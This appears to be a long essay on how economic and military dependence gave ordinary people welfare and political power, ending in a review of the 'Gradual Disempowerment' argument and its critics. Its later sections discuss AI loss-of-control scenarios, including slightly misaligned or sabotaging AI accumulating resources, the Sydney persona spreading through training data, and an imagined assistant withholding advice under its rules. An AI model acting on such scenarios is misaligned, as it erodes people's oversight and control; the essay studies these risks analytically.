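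Health followed a similar course. Life expectancy in England rose from about 35 in the 1780s to about 41 in the 1830s, according to E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield's reconstruction from parish registers, and then hardly moved until the 1870s. Conditions were much worse in the industrial towns. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimate that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. National life expectancy was about 50 by the first decade of the twentieth century and nearly 70 by 1950.

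British army records suggest that men born between the 1820s and the 1850s were shorter than those born just before them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the army was made up of volunteers, and taller, healthier men may have found better jobs as the economy grew. The average recruit could then have become shorter even if the average man did not. British men did become taller in the long run, with those born in 1996 growing about 9 cm taller than those born in 1896.

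Of the three cases, industrialisation is the clearest example of a change that few people chose and that greatly raised welfare. It weakens any argument that a change will be bad simply because nobody chose it. But a weaver who was twenty in 1810 would have been old before wages rose much. Competition also does not explain all the later gains. Much of the increase in life expectancy came from clean water, sewers and vaccination, which cities and governments provided and which mill owners did not need in order to compete.

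Control followed a different path from welfare. Workers lost control over their daily work before they gained more control over institutions. A handloom weaver who worked at home could decide when to start and stop, but in the factory the owner set the hours and fined workers who came late. Workers later gained influence over these conditions through unions and, as voting rights spread, through Parliament.

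### The Malthusian condition

England's population roughly doubled between 1781 and 1841. A similar doubling in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries had cut real wages severely, but this time wages held steady and even rose a little. The difference matters for the future because, for most of history, population growth had tended to use up the gains from better techniques, a mechanism the economist Thomas Malthus described in 1798.

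A simple version assumes that income per head is

*y* = *A* / √*N*

where *A* is the level of technology and *N* is the number of people who share a fixed amount of land. Let subsistence be an income of 1, the level at which births just balance deaths. With *A* at 10, the population settles at 100. If a better plough doubles *A*, income jumps to 2, more children survive and the population grows. It stops growing at 400, when income is back to 1. The plough has produced four times as many people, none of them richer than before. This is the Malthusian condition.

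People in that condition need not be starving, since births can balance deaths at a comfortable income if couples marry late or have few children. But any group that abandons this restraint will grow faster than the others. A sudden fall in population can also raise incomes for a time. English labourers earned much more after the Black Death killed a large part of the population, but they lost most of the gain over the next two centuries as the population recovered.

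Since about 1800, economies have grown faster than populations, so Malthus has seemed wrong. Bostrom thinks Malthus may have been wrong only about timing, because families may stay small only while human nature has not yet adapted to modern conditions. Before contraception, desires for sex and companionship were enough to produce large families, even without a strong wish for descendants. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, Bostrom expects natural selection to bring about this adaptation. People might evolve a direct wish for many children or an aversion to birth control, or a culture that favours large families might spread faster than any genetic change.

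In a 2009 essay, "This Is the Dream Time", the economist Robin Hanson argued more broadly that people today are so rich, and their circumstances so new, that they can hold beliefs and values that do nothing for their survival without much harm to themselves. Their ancestors could not do this, and their descendants probably will not be able to either. Assadi, who cites Hanson, writes that the modern era may prove "a brief non-malthusian interlude". Arithmetic supports his point that growth in income must eventually stop. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A population, by contrast, can begin to grow again whenever people have more children.

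Malthus's mechanism works only if people have more surviving children when they become richer, and for several generations they have mostly had fewer. The average woman had about five children in the 1960s and has slightly more than two today. In more than half of all countries, fertility is too low to keep the population steady without immigration. Fertility has fallen in rich and poor countries, under many religions and kinds of government.

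Those who expect a reversal point out that people with large families contribute more children to the next generation. If half of all women have one child and half have three, the average is two, but three-quarters of the children grow up in families of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. If children inherited a tenth of the difference between 2.5 and 2, through genes or upbringing, the next generation would average 2.05 children, other things being equal. The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that, because of such inheritance, world population is unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future. Bostrom cites research in which Catholic women had about 20% more reproductive success than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35% less than those with under seven years of schooling. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to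 about 400,000. At that rate, they would outnumber today's world population in under three hundred years.

That extrapolation is too simple because it assumes that the Amish would keep their large families and their children's loyalty after running out of farmland. Hutterite families, for example, have become much smaller since the 1950s. In the example above, inheritance adds 0.05 children per generation, while cultural change has removed almost three in about two generations. Selection would prevail only if it kept raising family size after culture had stopped lowering it, which might take many centuries or never happen. Even then, people would become poorer only if the population outgrew the economy.

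Human biology slows the process further, because a child takes about fifteen years to mature. Bostrom's worry is therefore much more pressing for minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. A population of copies that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year. No economy could keep up, and a government that promised each copy a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. Settling other planets would not help for long. Bostrom calculates that even if people expanded at the speed of light in every direction, their resources would grow roughly with the square of time, which any steadily doubling population eventually overtakes.

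## Why competition has often favoured ordinary people

Wages and life expectancy rose after 1840 in societies that were competing hard with each other, and optimists think the competition contributed. They argue that cooperative groups tend to beat less cooperative ones, and that rulers and employers who need people have to give them something in return, whether or not they are kind.

### Cooperation as a competitive advantage

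In *Nonzero* (2000), the journalist Robert Wright argues that history has a direction because people benefit from cooperating. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always another's loss, as in poker, and non-zero-sum if the players can gain or lose together. One of Wright's examples is the Shoshone of the American Great Basin, whose families mostly foraged alone. When rabbits were plentiful, many families joined up to drive them into a huge net that no single family could have used. Wright thinks new technology keeps creating such opportunities, and that societies that take them outcompete those that do not. This would explain why the remains of simpler societies are found deeper in the ground, a pattern Dafoe described to 80,000 Hours by quoting Wright.

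Biology offers older examples. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry describe how independent units repeatedly merged into larger ones. Single cells formed bodies, solitary insects formed colonies, and bacteria living inside other cells became mitochondria, which supply those cells with energy. The larger units spread because they could do things the smaller ones could not. But the parts gave up a great deal. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually have well over a thousand. Honeybee workers mostly raise the queen's young, and they eat the eggs other workers lay. Competition can therefore reward large-scale cooperation without preserving the independence of those who cooperate.

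Human groups undergo a similar process called cultural group selection, in which customs become more common because the groups that practise them survive, grow or attract imitators. In the nineteenth century, the Nuer of southern Sudan took much of their neighbours' land, partly because their kinship customs let them assemble larger raiding parties than the Dinka could. Customs can spread much faster through imitation than through the destruction of groups. Using records of warfare in New Guinea, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated that a single advantageous custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the destruction of groups.

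Cooperation among the Nuer benefited the Nuer but made their neighbours, the Dinka, less safe. A group that competes with others has reason to look after members who contribute to its success, but no general reason to look after outsiders or members who have nothing to contribute.

### Punishment and the words "or anything else"

Cooperation also has to survive cheats like those that ruined the bacterial cultures. People often punish cheats, but Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers sacrifice something for everyone's benefit, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than the punishers.

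Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, proposed a way for large groups to sustain cooperation. The disadvantage of cooperating stays the same however many cheats there are, but the disadvantage of punishing cheats shrinks as they become rare. Punishers are then barely worse off than anyone else, so modest competition between groups can keep them common. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, note that such punishment may evolve if groups die out often enough. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that cooperation doesn't need competition between groups, which would mean it could survive without war. In their simulations, selection between individuals is enough if punishers act only some of the time, cheats reform after punishment, and people belong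 to several overlapping groups.

However, punishment can enforce bad customs as well as good ones. This is the point of Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Suppose that people punish anyone who breaks a custom and also anyone who fails to punish. In a simplified version of the argument, following the custom costs *c*, helping to punish costs *k*, and suffering punishment costs *p*. Nobody gains by dropping out as long as

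*p* > *c* + *k*

If *c* is 2, *k* is 1 and *p* is 5, a person who drops out saves 3 and loses 5. The condition does not include how much good the custom does, so a cruel or useless custom can be as stable as a helpful one.

Duelling was such a custom. Alexander Hamilton opposed it on moral and religious grounds, and his eldest son had died in a duel. But when Aaron Burr challenged him in 1804, he thought refusing would end his influence in public life, so he accepted, and Burr killed him.

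Competition between groups can eliminate customs that weaken a group, but it may also spread harsh customs that help a group win. Spartan boys, for example, left home at seven for years of brutal training that served the army more than the boys. Cooperation protects the welfare of useful members to some extent, but it does much less to protect their control, because the punishment that stops cheats also stops dissenters.

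### Rulers who needed money and soldiers

Rulers had a direct reason to consider ordinary people, because they needed money and men from them to fight wars. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers who prepared for war had to bargain with whoever held the resources they needed. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but had to recall it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots.

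The political scientist David Stasavage finds such bargains far beyond Europe. In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he says that early democracy emerged independently in a wide variety of societies, including the Huron of North America. An online outline of his book, *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2022), explains that rulers who could not tax or coerce people by themselves had to work through local councils or notables. Rulers with a strong bureaucracy, or with a dense population within easy reach, could impose autocracy.

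People gained leverage where they could withhold their work, money or service, and where it was hard to force them. Being useful isn't enough by itself. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and used violence to stop them from leaving or bargaining. The labour shortage that raised English wages after the Black Death did not protect peasants in much of eastern Europe, where landowners eventually tied them to the land.

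The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Britain's elite extended the vote to avert revolt, because workers would not have believed any other promise. Suppose workers expect a revolt to gain them 50 over the next decade, but can organise one only this year. If the elite offers them 10 a year, nothing obliges it to keep paying once the danger has passed, so the offer may be worth only 10. If the vote lets workers secure 6 every year, it is worth 60 over the decade, and they have no reason to revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 Reform Act, reportedly said he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

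In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on democracy and automation, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratisation. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. But guns may be a poor measure of leverage, which can also be financial. In May 1832, British reformers threatened the government with a run on the Bank of England under the slogan "To stop the Duke, go for gold". The Reform Act passed within weeks, although it still left about four men in five without the vote.

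Von Knebel finds the military explanation stronger, because most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. On this explanation, the vote compensated people for risking their lives. Britain's Act of 1918 raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. It let most men vote at 21, but men who had served in the war could vote at 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

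War was neither necessary nor sufficient for ordinary people to gain political power. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. The Soviet Union could conscript people by terror, so it mobilised more than 30 million in the Second World War without having to let them choose their government.

### War and taxes on the rich

Mass armies also shifted more of the tax burden onto the rich. The New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* reports figures from *Taxing the Rich*, a book by Kenneth Scheve and Stasavage. In countries that mobilised for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920, compared with a rise from 10% to 17% in countries that did not. The contrast was smaller in the Second World War, when rates started higher and countries that stayed out also raised them steeply.

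In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) examined inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes, but little evidence that wider suffrage did, even though poor voters outnumber rich ones. They attribute the effect of mobilisation to the idea that, in fairness, a state that conscripts the labour of the poor should also carry out "the conscription of wealth", a phrase from the title of their earlier paper.

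Governments with huge war debts may have adopted progressive taxes because they needed the money. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separates the effect of debt from the effect of war deaths by comparing places within one country, which shared the same national debt. He mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War. Left-wing parties gained about 0.47 points of the vote between 1918 and 1935 for each extra percentage point in the death rate of a constituency's conscripts. Members of Parliament from the worst-hit places also voted more often for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that the need for revenue probably mattered too. He also cites research on Germany, where local war deaths increased support for the extreme right, so the same grievance could also strengthen a movement that would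 end elections.

Wealthy people can also resist higher taxes. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) argues that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. How long the effect lasts is less clear. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) reports a study by Juliana Londoño Vélez in which the effect of mass mobilisation persisted after the war ended. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, says that defenders of progressive taxes lost ground as memories of the wars faded. Both findings can be true if the effect lasts for decades but not forever. The top American income tax rate was still 91% in the late 1950s but had fallen to 28% by 1988. Canadians for Tax Fairness notes in its description of the book that new technology allows states to fight with fewer soldiers,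 so appeals to shared sacrifice no longer persuade people.

The vote gave people control over institutions, and progressive taxes helped pay for schools, pensions and health care. Both gains depended partly on people being useful to the state. Some writers on AI call this dependence "implicit alignment".

### States that live from oil

If rulers share power because they need people's taxes, rulers with another source of income, such as oil, should share less. In a review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some types of corruption. In poorer countries, it is also associated with violent conflict under certain conditions.

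Critics suspect that the causation runs the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that war and bad institutions leave a country dependent on resources because few other industries can grow there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Greater resource income seemed to go with less democracy in only 8 of 53 resource-reliant countries, and with more democracy in 19.

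Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They object that many oil states became somewhat more democratic only because the whole world did, and that countries without oil moved further and faster. They also argue that the curse is recent. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies captured most of the profit from oil in poor countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The yearly chance that a country would become a democracy changed as follows:

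| Oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

A dictatorship with a 3.70% chance of becoming a democracy each year would have a 56% chance of doing so within 22 years. At 0.74% a year, the chance would be 15%.

The timing fits the theory that rulers need to bargain only when they lack other income, although Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. The effect is also modest. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by between 1 and 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assume the change began. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. Haber and Menaldo's broader warning still applies, because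 oil does not determine how a country is governed.

Oil seems to keep dictatorships in place without, on average, undermining existing democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive a fall in the state's need for taxes, though Norway still needed its people for nearly everything else.

The effect on welfare varies more. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens high incomes and good public services but little say over who rules. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made average income among the highest in Africa, yet about three-quarters of the population was below the national poverty line in 2006. A ruler with oil money can afford to treat people well but has less need to. The Gulf states do need workers, but they hire most of them from abroad and can send them home, so these workers have little leverage.

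### The competitive record of democracies

Free societies might also spread because they outperform their rivals. Von Knebel cites a 2019 estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues that countries which become democratic end up with about 20% higher income per person. If the gain took 25 years, it would add about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year. That advantage is real but small enough for other causes to outweigh. China has grown much faster than democratic India since 1980. Evidence on whether democracies are more inventive is mixed. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies were generally less innovative, while others found no link.

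Democracies may also notice disasters sooner. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because reporters expose hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. In this case, voters' control over the government directly protects their welfare. In China between 1959 and 1961, by contrast, officials reported false harvest figures while tens of millions starved.

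The political scientist David Lake found that democracies had won about four-fifths of their wars with autocracies since 1816. They may fight better, or they may just choose their wars more carefully. Suppose two countries have equally good armies, and the chances of victory in possible wars are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A country that fights whenever its chance exceeds 50% will win 75% of its wars, and one that waits for 80% will win 90%. Such caution is good for citizens, but it does not help a country when a stronger neighbour attacks.

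Democracy may also have spread because powerful states happened to be democratic. Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* points out that democracies multiplied among the Greek cities while Athens was rising, and that Spartan-style oligarchies spread as Sparta grew more powerful. Democracies also spread as the United States and Western Europe gained the advantage in the late Cold War. If so, democracy's record depends on a few major contests that could have ended differently. The democracies' victory over Nazi Germany, for example, relied heavily on the Soviet army.

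### Whether the conditions will last

These mechanisms are tendencies that depend on certain conditions. Cooperation must be more profitable than conquest, and people must have something to contribute to it. They must be able to withhold their work, taxes or military service, and rulers must find it hard to coerce or replace them. Open societies have an advantage only while the knowledge and consent of many people make a country richer or stronger.

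Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, asks whether such conditions are permanent. Dictatorship was normal for most of the five thousand years since the first states, and democracy has been common for only about two centuries. Trends of that length often reverse, as democracy did in ancient Greece. Garfinkel draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain why democracy spread in modern times. Landowners had much to fear from poor voters, who could divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide, and they could threaten to invest elsewhere and might even profit from tax-funded schools. Industry also brought workers together in cities, where they could strike or riot.

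Widespread automation could remove much of this advantage. If machines did both the work and the fighting, people would gain little leverage by striking or refusing military service. The machines' owners would gain nothing from an educated public, and they would have more to lose from democracy, because a population living on transfers might vote for radical redistribution. Assuming, among other things, that people and states survive, Garfinkel estimates a roughly four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now.

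That number deserves little weight. Garfinkel gives examples of trends that reversed but does not count how many did, and he acknowledges that Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer than two centuries. More recent history is also more encouraging. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that economic development and party competition make democracies sturdier than they look, and that democracies that backslid more often survived than broke down. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates a very low risk of breakdown in the United States. Von Knebel, however, cites a finding that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they begin to turn towards autocracy. These findings probably differ because researchers require different amounts of decline before they count a case. But all of these records come from a period in which rich countries needed educated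 workers, so they cannot show how well democracy would survive without that need.

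## Gradual disempowerment

Ordinary people gained votes, wages and public services partly because rulers and employers needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) conclude that if AI gradually removed that need, people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state. This could happen even if no AI system rebelled and AI never made a sudden leap. It would be enough for companies, governments and individuals to keep choosing whatever works best for them. A version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025.

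The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing makes this automatic.
2. They do so because people steer them deliberately, and because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If they come to need people less, both of these ties weaken, and what they produce may drift away from what people want.
4. They already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
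5. They affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues use "fairly well" to mean only that these systems broadly give people what they want. They do not judge whether the systems are ethical, so the phrase leaves room for a great deal of injustice. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that such accounts assume too much about how well society functions today. A society that already corrects its mistakes badly is probably in more danger from AI. But if institutions serve people badly even while depending on them, that dependence protects people less than the argument assumes.

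### Explicit control and implicit alignment

People exercise explicit control when they deliberately try to steer a system, for instance by voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work for one. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it needs their work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply coffee mostly out of self-interest, so they don't have to care about the customer, and she doesn't have to organise anything. She gets her coffee because she has money, which she has mainly because somebody needs her work.

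Much explicit control also depends on institutions needing people. A strike gives workers leverage because their employer needs their labor, and even an election removes a government only if officials and soldiers accept the result. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the implicit alignment this need creates because no society has ever been without it.

That also makes the claim hard to test. The histories of oil states and slavery fit only a weaker version of it, that people tend to win concessions from those who need them and cannot easily coerce them.

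### The economy

Today's economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite data retrieved in December 2024 showing that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and pay for labour about 60%. Consumer spending was still about 68% of GDP in 2025. The labour share is harder to update because statisticians measure it in several ways. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of output in the non-farm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That measure excludes government and farming, so it doesn't show that the share has fallen six points from the paper's 60%. But the record low casts doubt on the paper's claim that the labour share has been remarkably stable for over a century.

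Several pressures could push people out of production. A company whose managers approve every purchase may lose business to a rival whose software orders parts in seconds. The rival can also copy that software to a thousand branches, whereas a new manager takes years to train. Companies that employ people face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to machines. Automation can also speed up because people expect it. If students expect software to take over translation, fewer of them study languages, and companies that later cannot find translators buy the software even if it is worse.

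As wages fell, companies would increasingly produce for the people who still had money. Most consumers would have less power to punish a harmful company by spending their money elsewhere. If people refused to work for a company on moral grounds, it could use machines instead.

However, falling wages move income from workers to owners of capital, and those owners are people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique of the paper, emphasizes this point. For machines to gain at the expense of all people, AI systems would have to own property or spend their owners' money on things the owners do not want. Competition does not obviously lead to AI systems owning property, since an investor can let her AI trade unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. The economic part of the argument is therefore much stronger as a warning to people who live on wages than as a warning to everyone.

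### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed human minds to carry them. This favoured those that helped their carriers, such as a good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes. It also limited the damage that harmful ones could do, because a sect that forbade its members to eat, for example, would soon die out.

AI gives ideas another way to spread. A model can write a story, recommend it and summarise it for other models, and the story can then end up in the data that companies use to train the next generation. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so accounts of Sydney entered the training data of later models. Even Llama 3.1, from a different company, would adopt the character after a few lines of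 prompting. Sydney did little harm and first spread because people found it fascinating, but it lasted partly because models could easily reproduce it.

People would have good reasons to let AI into their cultural lives. An AI companion is always patient, and AI entertainment is cheap and can match one person's tastes exactly. As more of social life passes through such systems, people who avoid them miss more of it. Societies have taken years to develop some resistance to spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them.

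*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If those values drifted, people might see nothing to correct. As evidence that this has begun, the paper claims that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but research on these effects is much more mixed. During the 2020 American election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. After three months, they found no measurable change in how polarised those users were.

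Human audiences would also remain if AI replaced human writers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people with money would still decide which culture to pay for. Those who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly, so others would be less likely to copy them. Learning from their example would work better against an addictive game than against a harm that takes decades to appear. This response also assumes that people keep their money, so it fails if the economic part of the argument for gradual disempowerment is right.

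### The state

Besides taxes and soldiers, governments need officials, and they need most people to obey most laws without being forced to. The people who carry out orders can also refuse them. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could weaken the ties between governments and their citizens. A government that taxed the profits of automated companies would depend less on its citizens' earnings. Surveillance systems could identify a protest before it grew, and protesters could not appeal to the conscience of autonomous weapons as they can with soldiers. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need their own AI to find out what the law required of them.

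Governments would still have strong reasons to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it could reduce crime and petty corruption and make public services more efficient. A country that held back might also fall behind its rivals. The paper quotes MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that, under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Elections could continue throughout, with politicians winning office, asking AI systems which laws to pass and leaving other AI systems to carry them out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this is fine if the systems really serve people, and that it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from AI that is more competent and better motivated than any human official. The standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is whether people can still take back the power they delegate. A parliament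 that could no longer govern without its AI advisers would gain very little from keeping the right to dismiss them.

### From profits to policy and back

Laws restrain companies and public opinion restrains governments, so a healthy system may be able to correct a failing one. But these systems can also influence one another in harmful ways. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking.

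A company that sells AI software to replace office staff, for example, might spend some of its growing profits on lobbyists, election campaigns and advertising. Legislators could then tax machines more lightly than workers, and voters would hear mostly about the benefits. More employers would buy the software, which would increase the company's profits again, while the people who lost their jobs would have less money for unions and campaigns of their own.

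Political spending on AI regulation has already begun. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a network of political funds that opposes strict AI regulation. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. So far this is ordinary lobbying by people with opposing aims, although much of the money on both sides comes from the AI industry.

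How far such a loop would go depends on its strength. Suppose that each unit of political influence the company gains brings it *g* more units in the next round. If *g* is below 1, an initial gain of one unit eventually grows to

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

The total is 2 when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing unless something outside the loop stops it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *g* is above zero, but their conclusion requires a large *g*, and they do not estimate its size.

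In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the paper counts only feedback that worsens the loss. People who lose from automation can organise against it. If they win back 0.3 units for every unit the company gains, a loop with a *g* of 1.1 behaves like one with a *g* of 0.8, and the total stops at 5.

Using one system to repair another can also backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains leverage over them just as they lose the leverage that came from paying taxes. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit (2025) complains that people keep relying on another system to solve the problem. When he raises concerns about the economy, they trust the state to redistribute. They answer concerns about the state by pointing to culture and democratic institutions, and concerns about culture by pointing to governance or economics.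 Each answer is reasonable by itself, but a falling need for people would weaken all three systems at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that failed for unrelated reasons.

### Losing control while growing richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but they may remain well off, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs despite living in a rich economy.

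Suppose that total income is 100, and that people decide how to spend 90 of it while AI systems decide the rest. After decades of automated growth, total income is 1,000 and people decide how to spend 200. Most of the economy might by then consist of computing centres working towards goals that mean nothing to anyone. People are relatively disempowered because their share has fallen from 90% to 20%, even though they have more than twice as much money as before. Now suppose that food, energy and housing used to cost people 50 in total, and that machines bidding for the same land and power raise the price to 400. People can't afford these basics with their 200, so their disempowerment has become absolute, although the price rise changed neither their income nor their share.

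Human art could flourish while people lost the ability to steer the wider culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

Relative disempowerment could leave people with better lives than today but no way to change course, much as if they lived under a benevolent custodian. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an enormous loss even if quality of life never fell.

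The final step in the paper's argument, from disempowerment to possible extinction, has the least support. Keeping everyone alive would take a tiny share of a very large economy, so people could survive with little influence. Their lives would be in danger if the price of basic goods kept rising with the economy, or if whoever controlled the resources was unwilling to share any of them.

### AI systems loyal to their users

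The most persistent objection in *Gradual disempowerment*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, is that people whose AI faithfully did what they wanted could ask it whether they were about to lose power and what to do about it. The AI could also invest and negotiate for them. Shareholders, board members and politicians would each have a selfish reason to act on the warning, so they would not need to cooperate or care about humanity.

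One of the paper's co-authors replied that this was a good objection, and that making AI faithful to its designers' intentions might be enough. He worried that people might knowingly enter a race to the bottom if avoiding it required large sacrifices, though they would probably avoid it if the sacrifices were small. Another participant added that an organisation whose members took days to consider an AI's advice would lose to one that let the AI decide in seconds. The objector answered that a truly loyal AI could make those quick decisions on its owner's behalf. Speed therefore defeats the objection only if building or checking a loyal system takes time and money that competitors save.

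Kulveit asks whom the AI would really be loyal to. Companies and governments will build the most capable systems, and by then weaker AI will already have changed how those institutions work. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined an assistant that tells its user that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would help. The assistant then says its government-approved rules prevent it from advising on this and offers mental health tips instead.

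Good advice also helps only the people who follow it. This matters less for keeping one's own wealth than for ending a race, because a race ends only if nearly everyone follows the advice. If half of the relevant officials let their assistants negotiate a treaty and the other half reject the idea, the race continues.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes further than the paper. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, because people would voluntarily give AI more and more power. The arguments about costs and divided loyalties show that this is possible, but they are too weak to show that it is the default.

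### Power in the hands of a few people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose their power if they had truthful advisers. These leaders are few and deal with each other repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to sustain. The critique's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite a solution to the technical problem of alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

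Defenders of the paper reply that leaders have less freedom than they seem to. A chief executive or prime minister often serves an institution in exchange for status and money, and can lose the job by resisting it. Owning capital may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example supports at most a relative decline, in which power passed to other people.

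Participants in the LessWrong discussion asked for a concrete story in which no human ends up in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers one. In its scenario, around twenty leading AI companies belong to several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The most profitable systems neither seek power nor fully serve their users. People adopt beliefs that justify what is profitable, for example that an AI has every right to pursue its own projects, or that nobody needs to care what happens in twenty years. They come to prefer assistants that play down the danger. A prudent minority invests its money and keeps some control, but its share shrinks because it is less willing to deploy AI.

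The critic found this version more convincing than expected, but it still depends on AI being slightly misaligned, which may not last. If the systems were aligned enough, millions of them could help finish the work of alignment, while systems misaligned enough to sabotage that work would pose the more familiar danger of AI seeking power for itself.

This is a serious objection to the claim that all people would lose control, but most people can take little comfort from it. If five hundred people owned all the machines, humanity would in some sense still be in charge, but nearly everyone would have lost control over their institutions, and their welfare would depend on the owners' goodwill.

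### Time to notice and resist

A slow process should be easier to stop than a sudden one, because people can study it as it unfolds and use AI to help them respond, and their motive to act grows with their losses. But their leverage may shrink at the same time. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded because the studios still needed writers, and the same strike would achieve little if the studios no longer needed them.

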